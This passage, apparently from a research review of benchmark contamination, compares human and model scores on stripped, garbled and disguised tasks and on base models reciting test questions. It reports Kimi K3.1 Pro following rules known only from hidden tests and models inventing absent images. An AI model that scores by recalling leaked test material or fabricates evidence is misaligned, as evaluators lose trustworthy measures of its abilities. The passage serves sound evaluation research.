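*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes keeping the options and pooling them across questions. For example, the solver sees five questions with all 20 of their options and may use each option only once. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A solver who recognises the right answers does just as well, but elimination becomes much harder. In Batalis's question about the capital of Laos, ruling out London, Paris and Rome would no longer be enough if the pool also contained the capitals of Bhutan and East Timor.

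The paper calls the drop from the ordinary score to the pooled score the "elimination credit". The calculation assumes that no option borrowed from another question is also correct. Experts would have to check this for WMDP-Bio, where many questions cover closely related subjects.

### Image questions without the image

Evaluators can also withhold the image from a question that depends on one. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions in the July 2026 release of the Virology Capabilities Test require images. The report covers only the other 107, on which experts scored 21.1%. Those questions never had images, so the result doesn't show how much images matter. To measure that, an evaluator would have to ask the 172 image questions without their images. The closest published evidence comes from medicine.

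*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that pair a short description of a patient with one or more images. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Since the text might be enough to answer many of these questions, the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without the images, while guessing among five options would give about 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it frequently refused to answer.

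GPT-5 seems to have relied on the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which is chance level. With the image, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options no longer fit the picture.

One possible explanation is that question-writers choose wrong options that resemble the right diagnosis, so the right one has the most in common with the others. Random replacements would remove that clue. Memorisation could produce the same result, because many of these questions are online and the altered list would no longer match the one the model had seen. A human score would help here too, because the clinicians judged that the questions needed the image but did not try to answer without it. They might also have beaten 20% by studying the options.

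*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of image or video questions. With the visual material removed, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This measure makes the problem look larger than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 60% with images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy but, on four-option questions, only 57% of its lead over chance.

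In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public practice questions from ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the separate test questions, it outscored all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test. The trained model had probably learned what right answers in this set tend to look like.

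The radiologists had worked with the X-rays and would hardly have done better without them, so the result comes close to a case C finding even though nobody measured how radiologists do from the text alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since they presumably had not practised on thousands of questions from the same set.

The wording of the prompt also affects scores. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. When they didn't mention the omission, models often described a nonexistent image and reasoned from it. An evaluator who tells the model that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much of the ordinary score depends on cues in the text.

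Some tests do depend on their images. On *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses Chinese online medical consultations, images raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. The consultations were chosen because the patient's pictures were relevant to the doctor's reply.

A small drop does not always mean the image was unnecessary. *JMed48k* (2026) compares scores on Japanese medical licensing questions with and without their images. For models specialised in medicine, the images added at most about eight points in any profession, and in one profession the models did slightly better without them. But in most professions these models scored below 30% even with the images, so they may have been bad at reading them.

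### Radiologists with the evidence covered

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) is a rare study that includes human scores on the altered material. Each question asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia. For 100 X-rays that did show the finding, the researchers blacked out a rectangle that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. They recorded the answers of two other radiologists, who read both the original and the altered images.

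If the marked area had been essential, the two radiologists should have lost most of their correct answers without it. One kept 62% of them and the other kept 87%. The three image-reading AI models that responded sensibly to changes in the X-ray kept between 72% and 80% of theirs. The radiologists could often answer from what remained, so the models' results alone don't show that they were answering without the evidence.

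Part of the explanation is that the rectangles were imperfect. One of the two radiologists judged that only 50 of the 100 covered the main location of the finding. On those 50, one radiologist kept 38% of their correct answers and the other kept 76%. Some of the correct answers they kept may also reflect a tendency to say "yes", which was right in all 100 cases. The two radiologists differed so much that a baseline from either one alone would have been misleading.

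The same study shows what can go wrong when an evaluator removes the image completely. The researchers replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The models that normally used the image then said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy equaled the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. A text-only model said "yes" to most questions and scored 91.8% on the part of the test where every finding was present.

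Lotfinia and colleagues therefore prefer to swap in an X-ray from another patient for whom the opposite answer is correct. A solver that reads the image should change its answer, whatever its default answer is. The systems that used the image changed about half of the answers they had got right. When the replacement X-ray had the same correct answer as the original, they changed only 18% to 26%. The difference shows that their answers depended partly on the content of the image, which their accuracy without an image could not have shown.

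Human scores on degraded images depend heavily on the viewing conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on pictures with two-option questions. Average accuracy was 66.9% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored above the lower human average and six scored above the higher one. A claim that people cannot solve an altered image question is therefore hard to assess unless the evaluator reports how long people could look at the image and what they knew beforehand.

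### Garbled programming tasks

An evaluator can also damage a task gradually and track how quickly the score falls. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to tasks from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. It uses 20 tasks from around 2015 and 20 from March 2025. The old tasks were almost certainly in the training data of the five models tested, but the new ones were unlikely to be, because all five models came out before March 2025.

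They garbled each task in three ways, by adding typing errors, deleting random words or cutting off the end. Each method had ten levels of severity, up to 1.0. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. A model's program counted as correct if it passed every test case, usually two or three per task.

| Result | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
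| Average score on the readable text | 61% | 33% |
| Relative fall in score at level 0.3 | 5% | 49% |
| Level at which the score had halved | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Correct programs above level 0.7 | 122 of 900 (13.6%) | 0 of 900 |

For comparison, four researchers with strong coding and mathematical skills looked at randomly chosen examples and estimated what share they could understand. None judged any coding task solvable above level 0.5. Yet all five models solved a task cut down to "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The original asks for a program that reverses the digits of a number, which nobody could infer from that fragment without already knowing the task.

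The new tasks make the experiment much more convincing. If the models had just been good at repairing damaged text, they should have repaired the new tasks too. The new tasks were harder even when readable, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. If the models had kept the same share of their starting score on the new tasks as on the old ones, they would have solved about 65 of the 900 most heavily garbled versions, but they solved none. However, harder tasks may suffer more from the same amount of damage because their solutions depend on more details.

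Sendyka and colleagues also garbled 20 problems from MATH, a public set of mathematics problems released in 2021. The score halved by level 0.19, sooner than on the new programming tasks. This might suggest that the models had not seen the problems before, but they still solved some at the harshest level. The researchers suspect that the score fell early because MATH problems are four to six times shorter than LeetCode tasks, so each lost word matters more. The speed of the fall is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator can compare it with results on fresh tasks of similar length and difficulty.

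The researchers wrote lookalikes of a famous LeetCode problem, "median of two sorted arrays", to see whether the models were repairing the text or matching it to something familiar. The original gives two sorted lists and asks for the median of all the numbers combined. One lookalike asked for a separate median for each list and did not say that the lists were sorted. Although the instructions were readable, all five models wrote a program for the original problem instead.

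Another lookalike described two sorted lists joined end to end and asked which was longer. Every model solved the readable version. When the text was garbled, three models mistook it for the median problem, two wrote unrelated programs, and none identified the real task. Sendyka and colleagues call this behaviour "eager pattern matching" and conclude that it had more influence than error correction. The result supports that view, but the evidence comes from a handful of hand-written tasks. The garbling may also have removed the words that distinguished the lookalike from the original.

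The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. The four researchers reported whether they thought they could understand the tasks but did not try to solve them, so their answers are not directly comparable with the models' scores, as the paper acknowledges. People who dismissed a garbled task might have solved it if they had tried. A programmer who had practised on LeetCode for months might well recognise "Given a signed 32-bit integ". A fairer human baseline would include such programmers and record whether they had seen the task before.

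The five models are well out of date. Newer ones still answer when necessary material is missing, as GPT-5.1 did with absent images and Gemini 3 Flash did with the linguistics puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova altered. They may also be better at repairing damaged text, so a current model might solve a new task that is too garbled for people to solve. The point at which people fail is therefore a poor threshold for suspecting leakage, and it becomes more important to test fresh tasks alongside old ones.

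Developers of dangerous capability evaluations could make the same comparison if they have kept some questions private. They would first check that the public and private questions were similar in length and difficulty, then garble both sets in the same way. If a model's score fell much faster on the private questions, leakage would be a likely reason for its success on the public ones.

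## Tasks disguised so that the solution stays the same

Unlike a stripped or garbled task, a disguised task keeps everything the solver needs. It changes only the wording or symbols, so the same steps still lead to the answer. If a question about adding 17 and 25 apples is reworded to be about bus tickets, someone who can add will still solve it, but someone who has only memorised the answer to the apples question may get stuck.

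A fall in a model's score on disguised tasks can therefore look like proof of memorisation even if the disguise made the tasks harder for everyone. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, rewrote logic problems in equivalent but less direct forms. GPT-5's performance fell by 27% on average, and they concluded that current models parse questions without deep understanding. But one type of rewrite described family relationships through indirect chains, such as "my mother's brother's daughter" instead of "my cousin". Most people would take longer to work these out, so the rewritten problems may have been harder for people too.

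### Subtracting the human fall

If people solve both versions too, their results show how much difficulty the disguise added. The evaluator subtracts their fall from the model's to get the excess drop:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's disguised score) − (people's original score − people's disguised score)

If a model's score falls from 80% to 60% and the human score falls from 70% to 55%, the excess drop is 20 − 15 = 5 percentage points. The model lost 5 points more than the added difficulty explains, perhaps because it had memorised some answers or knew something that helped only with the original wording. An excess drop near zero suggests that the disguise only made the task harder.

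Each person should see only one version of a task, since solving the original would make the disguised copy easier. Participants must also lack the knowledge that the disguise is meant to make useless. Welsh speakers, for example, would do worse on a puzzle about Welsh once they could no longer recognise the language. Subtracting the drop in their scores from the model's drop would hide the effect the evaluator was looking for.

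### Respelling a language

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt at this comparison. It uses 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, the competition whose puzzles Majmudar and Filatova altered by deleting examples. Khouja and colleagues kept the examples and respelled the unfamiliar language by swapping its letters around. They also replaced its name with "Language X" and removed cultural details that might identify it. They respelled most puzzles in six different ways. A model that knows Finnish cannot use that knowledge on respelled Finnish, but a solver who works out the grammar from the examples can follow the same steps as before.

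A careless swap can ruin a puzzle. The Turkish ending that means "-less" has four spellings, and the last vowel before it decides which one to use:

| Ending | Used after |
|---|---|
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |
| -sız | a, ı |

The two vowels in each row go together because speakers make them with a similar lip shape and with the tongue similarly far forward or back. Suppose a swap turned e into a, and i into ü. Under the first rule, words with a or ü as their last vowel would then take -süz. These two vowels share neither lip shape nor tongue position, so a solver could no longer see why they take the same ending. If the examples included only one of them, the solver could not infer the ending for the other. Khouja and colleagues therefore swap whole rows and never split one.

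Each puzzle had its own rules for disguising words. In one about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* came from the English word "box". Loanwords that helped in this way kept their spelling.

Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad, who had no part in the project, then audited a sample and confirmed that every puzzle in it could still be solved by the same steps. One thought the new spellings made the puzzles slightly harder because they looked less familiar, and the other did not think they made any difference. Both found the puzzles disorienting because they remembered the originals. Experts like these can confirm that a solution still exists, but they cannot say how many points a beginner will lose because of the new spellings.

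### What the trial with 172 people measured

To find out, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people online and gave each one a puzzle in either its original spelling or a new one, chosen at random. All spoke only English and had at least an undergraduate degree. They had up to 45 minutes and earned a bonus for a good score. The six puzzles came from the two easiest levels, for children aged 10 to 14, and Google Translate did not help with any of them.

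People scored 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. The researchers describe this as a fall of 5.7%, meaning percentage points, which is 26% of the original score. After they adjusted for how many people got each puzzle, the estimate was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.07. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 11.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate.

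Over the full set of 82 puzzles, the best models fell from about 59% to 48%, or 11 points. Subtracting the human fall gives:

11 − 5.7 = 5.3 points

Uncertainty in the human figure alone means this excess drop could be anywhere from about −1 to 11 points, so respelling could have made the puzzles harder by the same amount for people and models.

This subtraction also compares 82 puzzles of all levels with six easy ones. On those six, the average model fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, so the excess drop is about 7 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 13. But Khouja and colleagues also report a smaller fall on the same six puzzles, 8.6 points, from about 45% to 37%, presumably averaged over a different set of models. They add that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fell by about as much as people did. Today's leading models are reasoning models, so the most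 relevant estimate of the excess drop on these six puzzles is close to zero.

The results for individual puzzles vary widely. The table uses the averages behind the 7-point figure, and a negative fall means that scores rose.

| Puzzle | People's fall (points) | Models' fall (points) | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ligurian | −1.9 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Warlpiri | −4.8 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Umbrian | 7.1 | 11.3 | 4.2 |
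| Tariana | 7.1 | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Amele | 11.7 | 4.5 | −7.2 |
| Kabyle | 15.7 | 4.4 | −11.3 |

Only 13 to 15 people attempted each version of a puzzle, so much of this variation could be chance. The biggest excess drop is on the Ligurian puzzle, where people scored 22.9% on the original and 24.8% on the respelled version. Random answers would score 28.6%. People who are already guessing cannot do much worse, so we can't conclude from their steady score that respelling left the puzzle equally hard.

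The same problem affects the whole trial, since only half of the participants beat random guessing even though these were children's puzzles. The trial may therefore understate how much difficulty respelling adds, which would make the excess drop look too large. It also provides no information about the two hardest levels, which supply 72% of the questions in the full set. Experienced puzzle-solvers might lose fewer points than novices because they know what patterns to look for. Some evidence also suggests that people spent less time on the respelled puzzles, so part of their drop in score may reflect lower effort.

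The best models lost more than people did in percentage points, but less as a share of their original score (19% against 26%). Neither scale is clearly right when the models start at 59% and people at 22%, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, and preferably recruit people whose original scores are close to the model's.

### Leaked answers or knowledge of the language

Other results from the same study are better evidence that models used what they already knew. In a "no-context" test, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still scored 8% in the original spelling, compared with 2% after respelling. Excluding answers that are easy to guess (digits, single letters and yes or no), the scores were 7% and 1%. In one case, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh with no examples to work from.

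This result does not depend on a human comparison. Nobody can reason their way to the Welsh sentence without the examples, so respelling could not have made the reasoning harder. The effect is small, and it was even smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 2% to 1% on the same kind of answers.

GPT-4o might have memorised the puzzle's answer, or it might know Welsh. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers tested four models on five 2025 competition puzzles that were not yet online.

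| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 10% | 8% |

All four models did worse after respelling, even though they could not have seen the puzzles in training. Khouja and colleagues conclude that memorised answers do not fully explain the drop, and that knowledge of the languages contributes. The first conclusion follows, but the second needs more support. The models' scores fell by 6 points on average, about as much as people's scores fell on the easy puzzles, so added difficulty could account for the drop. The study has no human scores for the 2025 puzzles.

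The stronger evidence is that models' scores fell furthest on widely spoken languages. Respelling lowered their scores by nearly 60 points on the Japanese, Finnish and Italian puzzles. At the two hardest levels, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers. Models know these languages better because there is more training text in them, but any difficulty that respelling adds should not depend on the number of speakers.

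Respelling could also make the puzzles harder in a way that affects only models. A model reads text in tokens, which are chunks of letters that often occur together, and a respelled word breaks into unusual chunks. Subtracting the drop in human scores cannot correct for this, because people don't read in tokens. The researchers tested this explanation by making one multilingual model read the unfamiliar language letter by letter. Its score on respelled puzzles fell from 5.0% to 3.5% rather than rising, which is evidence against the explanation, though a model that scores 5% is a poor choice for the test.

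### People and models reading the same obfuscated code

Two studies from 2026 apply the comparison to understanding obfuscated code, a skill closer to those in cyber evaluations. Programmers obfuscate code by rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. Companies do this to protect their software, and malware writers do it to hide what their programs do. Understanding obfuscated code is part of reverse engineering, which attackers and defenders both need.

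Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, gave 50 computer science undergraduates short functions in Python or JavaScript and asked them to predict the output for a given input. The students worked under supervision without AI tools or the internet. There were 20 functions, each in five versions:

- the original
- one with uninformative names for its variables
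- one with misleading names
- one with its control flow (the order in which the program runs its steps) rearranged into a less readable form
- one with both uninformative names and rearranged control flow

No student saw the same function twice. Accuracy fell from 40.5% on the originals (53 of 131 answers) to 31.1% on the versions with both changes (37 of 119). Treating each answer as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 21 points for this 9.4-point drop.

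Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same versions to seven small open models. Five never scored above 24%, so their scores had little room to fall. The table shows how far the other two fell from their scores on the original code.

| Change to the code | People's fall (points) | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B: fall (excess drop) | SmolLM3-3B: fall (excess drop) |
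|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative names | 1.8 | −0.4 (−2.2) | 1.0 (−0.8) |
| Misleading names | 2.4 | 12.0 (9.6) | 10.8 (8.4) |
| Rearranged control flow | 6.3 | 6.8 (0.5) | 7.4 (1.1) |
| Uninformative names and rearranged control flow | 9.4 | 7.6 (−1.8) | 12.0 (2.6) |

For most of the changes, the models lost about as many points as people did. Misleading names are the exception, with the models losing more. That gap comes almost entirely from Python, so it is weak evidence that models rely on names more than people do. In JavaScript, misleading names lowered accuracy by 17 points for people, 20 for DeepSeek and 13 for SmolLM3. In Python, the models lost 5 and 8 points, while people's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50%.

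Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names had encouraged hasty assumptions, and that students traced the code more carefully without them. With about 60 answers per version, a rise of this size could also be luck. Either way, the excess drop of 8 to 10 points depends on a human result that needs repeating.

Two solvers can also lose the same number of points on different tasks, and the excess drop would not show this. Le and colleagues therefore checked whether the same versions were hard for models and people. For the four reasoning models, the correlation between model and human accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the other three models it was close to zero. The model with the highest correlation got only about 4% of its answers right, so the correlation is a poor measure of how good a model is.

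A current leading model would probably get nearly all of these short functions right in every version. An evaluator repeating the comparison with such a model would need longer programs and more experienced programmers.

### Disguised hacking challenges

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built disguised versions of an actual cyber capability test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program to recover a secret text, the "flag". The researchers made 23 disguised versions of each of 16 challenges from two public collections. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran some of the nine at two reasoning settings.

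| Change to the program | Average score |
|---|---|
| New names and added comments | 96.1% |
| Redundant loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with new names | 55.7% |
| An obfuscation tool that encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

The experiment had no human group. The researchers confirmed each version was still solvable by running the challenge's known solution on it. That proves the weakness is still there, but not that a person could find it as easily as before. Human scores would matter most for the last row. Someone who receives compressed code has to unpack it first, so the tool adds a step to the solution as well as hiding it. The 28.4% score may largely measure skill at unpacking.

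The high scores are easier to interpret without a human comparison. If a model's score barely falls after a change, its excess drop can be large only if people's scores rise. The 96.1% is therefore good evidence that these models did not depend on recognising familiar names. They may still have memorised how to solve these public challenges, because changing the names leaves the method intact. The researchers also picked challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, so the results are weak evidence about harder ones.

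Published biology tests that give both people and models a disguised version are hard to find. Writing one would take expert rules like those for the Turkish vowels, because even replacing one virus with another in a laboratory question can change the correct answer. Alcohol, for example, inactivates viruses with a fatty outer envelope much more easily than most viruses without one.

### Capability as an average over wordings

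Rewording can also make a score more accurate, even if the evaluator has no suspicion of leakage. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should say what they mean by capability before they measure it. One of their definitions treats the result on question *i* as a sum:

result = θᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ (theta) is the model's capability on the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of the wording *x*ᵢ, and εᵢ (epsilon) is random error. Jo and Wilson assume that the wording effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Capability is then the model's average result over those wordings.

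An ordinary test uses only one wording per question. The same few people usually write all the questions, so their wording may bias scores in the same direction, and adding more questions in the same style will not cancel that bias. When Jo and Wilson tried 20 rewordings per question on seven small models, they found that the original wording had made some scores too high or too low by as much as 15 points.

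Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many results on individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases. Human annotators confirmed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases they checked had exactly the same meaning as the originals. The annotators did not answer the questions, so the study cannot show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

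Jo and Wilson do not set a minimum number of variants, and the number differs between studies. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five per question. The benefit of using more can be roughly estimated. Right-or-wrong results vary most when the model succeeds on half of the wordings, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. In that case, the standard error from wording is 50 / √(*n* × *m*), where *n* is the number of questions and *m* is the number of wordings of each.

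| Wordings per question | Standard error, one question | Standard error, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 22 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 11 points | 1.1 points |

Five wordings are therefore enough for a fairly stable overall score on 100 questions, but even 20 wordings leave a lot of doubt about any single question. The calculation assumes that the wordings are independent. If one language model writes all of them in a similar style, they may share a bias that adding more of them will not remove.

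Adding more wordings also does little to make the estimate of the excess drop more precise if most of the uncertainty comes from the human results. In the trial by Khouja and colleagues, the drop in human scores was uncertain by about 6 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many participants, or nearly 700 people.

Someone also has to check the variants. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human reviewers rejected 10% of the machine-written instructions for one set of tasks and about 16% for another. Suppose 16% of a test's variants were faulty and a model got all of those wrong. If the model scored 90% on the sound variants, its overall score would be about 76%, and the 14-point drop would look like a weakness in the model.

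The average may not be the most useful summary for dangerous capabilities. GPT-5 averaged 48% on the respelled puzzles, but only 29% when each question was scored on its worst respelling. An attacker is more interested in the best case, because they can keep rephrasing a request until the model gives a good answer. Faghih and colleagues measure this as the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. Lucky guesses inflate that figure on multiple-choice tests, as they may have for the shuffled sentences that Sinha and colleagues tested. An attacker also benefits from the best case only if they can recognize the right answer, as an expert might. A novice who can't will get something closer to the model's average.

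## Leaked tests: recited questions, hidden rules and impossible tasks

A lower score on disguised or garbled tasks is only indirect evidence of contamination, because the change may have made the tasks harder. It is much more direct evidence when a model writes out test questions that evaluators haven't given it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues looked for this in four public base models. A base model has been trained to continue text, but not yet to follow instructions or hold conversations.

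Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and a new question. The model continues the text with an answer, and the software cuts it off there. Qin and colleagues removed the cut-off, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. Base models often go on to write more questions and answers in the same format. A model that has never seen the test has to make these up. The researchers compared the extra questions with the rest of the test, leaving out the solved examples and the question they had asked.

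One of the tests was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their official solutions, including the typing error "examble" in problem 67. A programmer who saw only the prompt could not have produced that text.

The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any accompanying options or passage, and the official answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing. Paraphrases did not count, and neither did a working program that differed from the official one. The table shows the results for four of the 20 tests and the average scores over all 20.

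| Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

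Even a complete match is weak evidence of leakage if someone could have worked out the text without having seen it. WinoGrande, another of the 20 tests, consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. One sentence says that Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so Maria always got the easier cases. A reader can guess that its twin says "harder" and that the answer is Sarah. All four models "recited" between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited almost nothing on most other tests. Qin and colleagues say that these matches should not count as evidence of leakage.

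### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The Anti-Hack score in the last row treats every recited question as if the model had got it wrong:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to questions the model did not recite / all questions

ERNIE has the highest ordinary average of the four models and the lowest Anti-Hack average. DeepSeek's average drops by only 1.5 points, and about a third of that drop comes from WinoGrande, which the calculation includes despite the researchers' warning.

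The Anti-Hack score gives no credit for questions the model recited, even if it could have answered them without having seen them. ERNIE recited all but six of the HumanEval problems, so its score falls from 100% to 3.7%, the highest it could get. The model may still be able to solve more than 3.7% of such problems without having seen them.

A better way to estimate the effect of leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the others. The published figures allow this calculation for ERNIE:

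| Test | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, leakage may have made little difference, because ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it did not recite. The gap is much larger on GPQA-Main, where the questions are harder. ERNIE scored 50% on the unrecited questions, close to the other three models' scores on the whole test (48% to 51%). If ERNIE would also have scored 50% on the recited questions had they not leaked, leakage raised its GPQA-Main score by about nine points, from 50% to 59%. The Anti-Hack score subtracts 26 points, far more than this estimate.

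That estimate could overstate the effect of leakage, because the recited questions might have been easier. It could also understate the effect, because ERNIE may have trained on questions that it did not recite.

### Why a model that recites nothing may still have seen the test

The strict rule can miss a lot of leakage, as results on HumanEval+ show. This benchmark reuses the HumanEval problems but checks programs more thoroughly, and its stored solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% together with the stored solution. Because the strict rule counts only that 6.1% as leaked, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is 79%, six points below its ordinary score. If reciting the problem alone counted as leakage, the Anti-Hack score would be 1%.

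Another limitation is that the models could write only 256 tokens on MMLU, a large general knowledge test, which is enough for a few short questions. A model might also have learned the questions in a different order or layout, and this prompt might not make the model recite them. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no matches does not show that the training data were free of test questions.

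Training data can also give away an answer without containing the question. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that removing exact copies of test questions may leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and machine-written variants. They had copies of a model delete parts of each question, reword it and add irrelevant text, then had the model answer from the combined result. Several models sometimes did better this way than when a single copy passed on the full question. Song and colleagues think the fragments helped the models recall the test. The improvement could also be due to chance, because they used only 100 questions and tried several numbers of copies, or the copies may have added useful hints while rewording.

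If the training data are public, researchers can search them directly for test material. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the roughly four million published tables used to train Tabula-8B, a model that predicts missing values in tables. They found complete overlap with a test set about women in the US labour force, on which the model had scored 99.6%. They also found leakage that standard duplicate removal misses, because a table can help with a test question without containing the same record.

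Most developers of leading models keep their training data private, so only they can search it. Usually, only they can also run the recitation probe on their base models. None of the 20 tests that Qin and colleagues used was a dangerous capability evaluation, but a developer could run the same probe on a public one such as WMDP.

### Rules that the instructions did not contain

An agent task usually comes with hidden tests, programs that check the finished work and that the agent is not supposed to see. Sometimes these tests enforce a rule that the instructions leave out. An agent might follow such a rule by luck, because it is standard practice in the field, or because it remembers the test.

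Qin and colleagues describe an earlier audit by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They tested it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model wrote out rules as if they were in its instructions, though they existed only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

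Qin and colleagues repeated the audit in two ways. First, they let each tested model work normally and had another AI model look for hidden rules in what it wrote. They ignored any rule that the tested model could have found in its instructions or tool output. Second, they wrote the opening of the tested model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one hidden rule appeared.

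| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 14.3% (9 of 63) | 1.6% (1 of 63) |
| When listing its instructions | 51.5% (34 of 66) | 9.1% (6 of 66) |

In one task, the agent has to harmonise a tune for four voices in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests limit how high or low each voice may go, but these ranges are not in the instructions. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it included all four ranges.

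A human solvability check here would test whether a skilled person could have inferred the rule from the task. A trained musician probably could have come close, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, although the books differ by a note or two. A model trained on those textbooks might state the same ranges without having seen the tests.

Another example is harder to explain this way. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro identified a physical reason to apply an additional correction to its calculation, but left it out because it mistakenly believed its instructions forbade it. The hidden test accepted the uncorrected result. An expert might also have left out the correction, but would have had no reason to believe that the instructions forbade it.

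The higher rate, 51.5%, is difficult to interpret without a human comparison. A model that has to list instructions may include sensible guesses, and some of these will match the hidden tests. Kimi K3's 9.1% gives a rough idea of how often this happens, but K3.1 Pro is a newer model and may be better at guessing what a careful test-writer would check. A small study could provide the comparison by giving specialists the same instructions and asking them to list every requirement they would expect. If they named half of the rules that K3.1 Pro stated, the case for leakage would be much weaker. The audit's strongest evidence does not depend on this comparison. The model kept following an old rule after the auditors had contradicted it in the task file, which good guessing cannot explain.

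### Changed coding tasks

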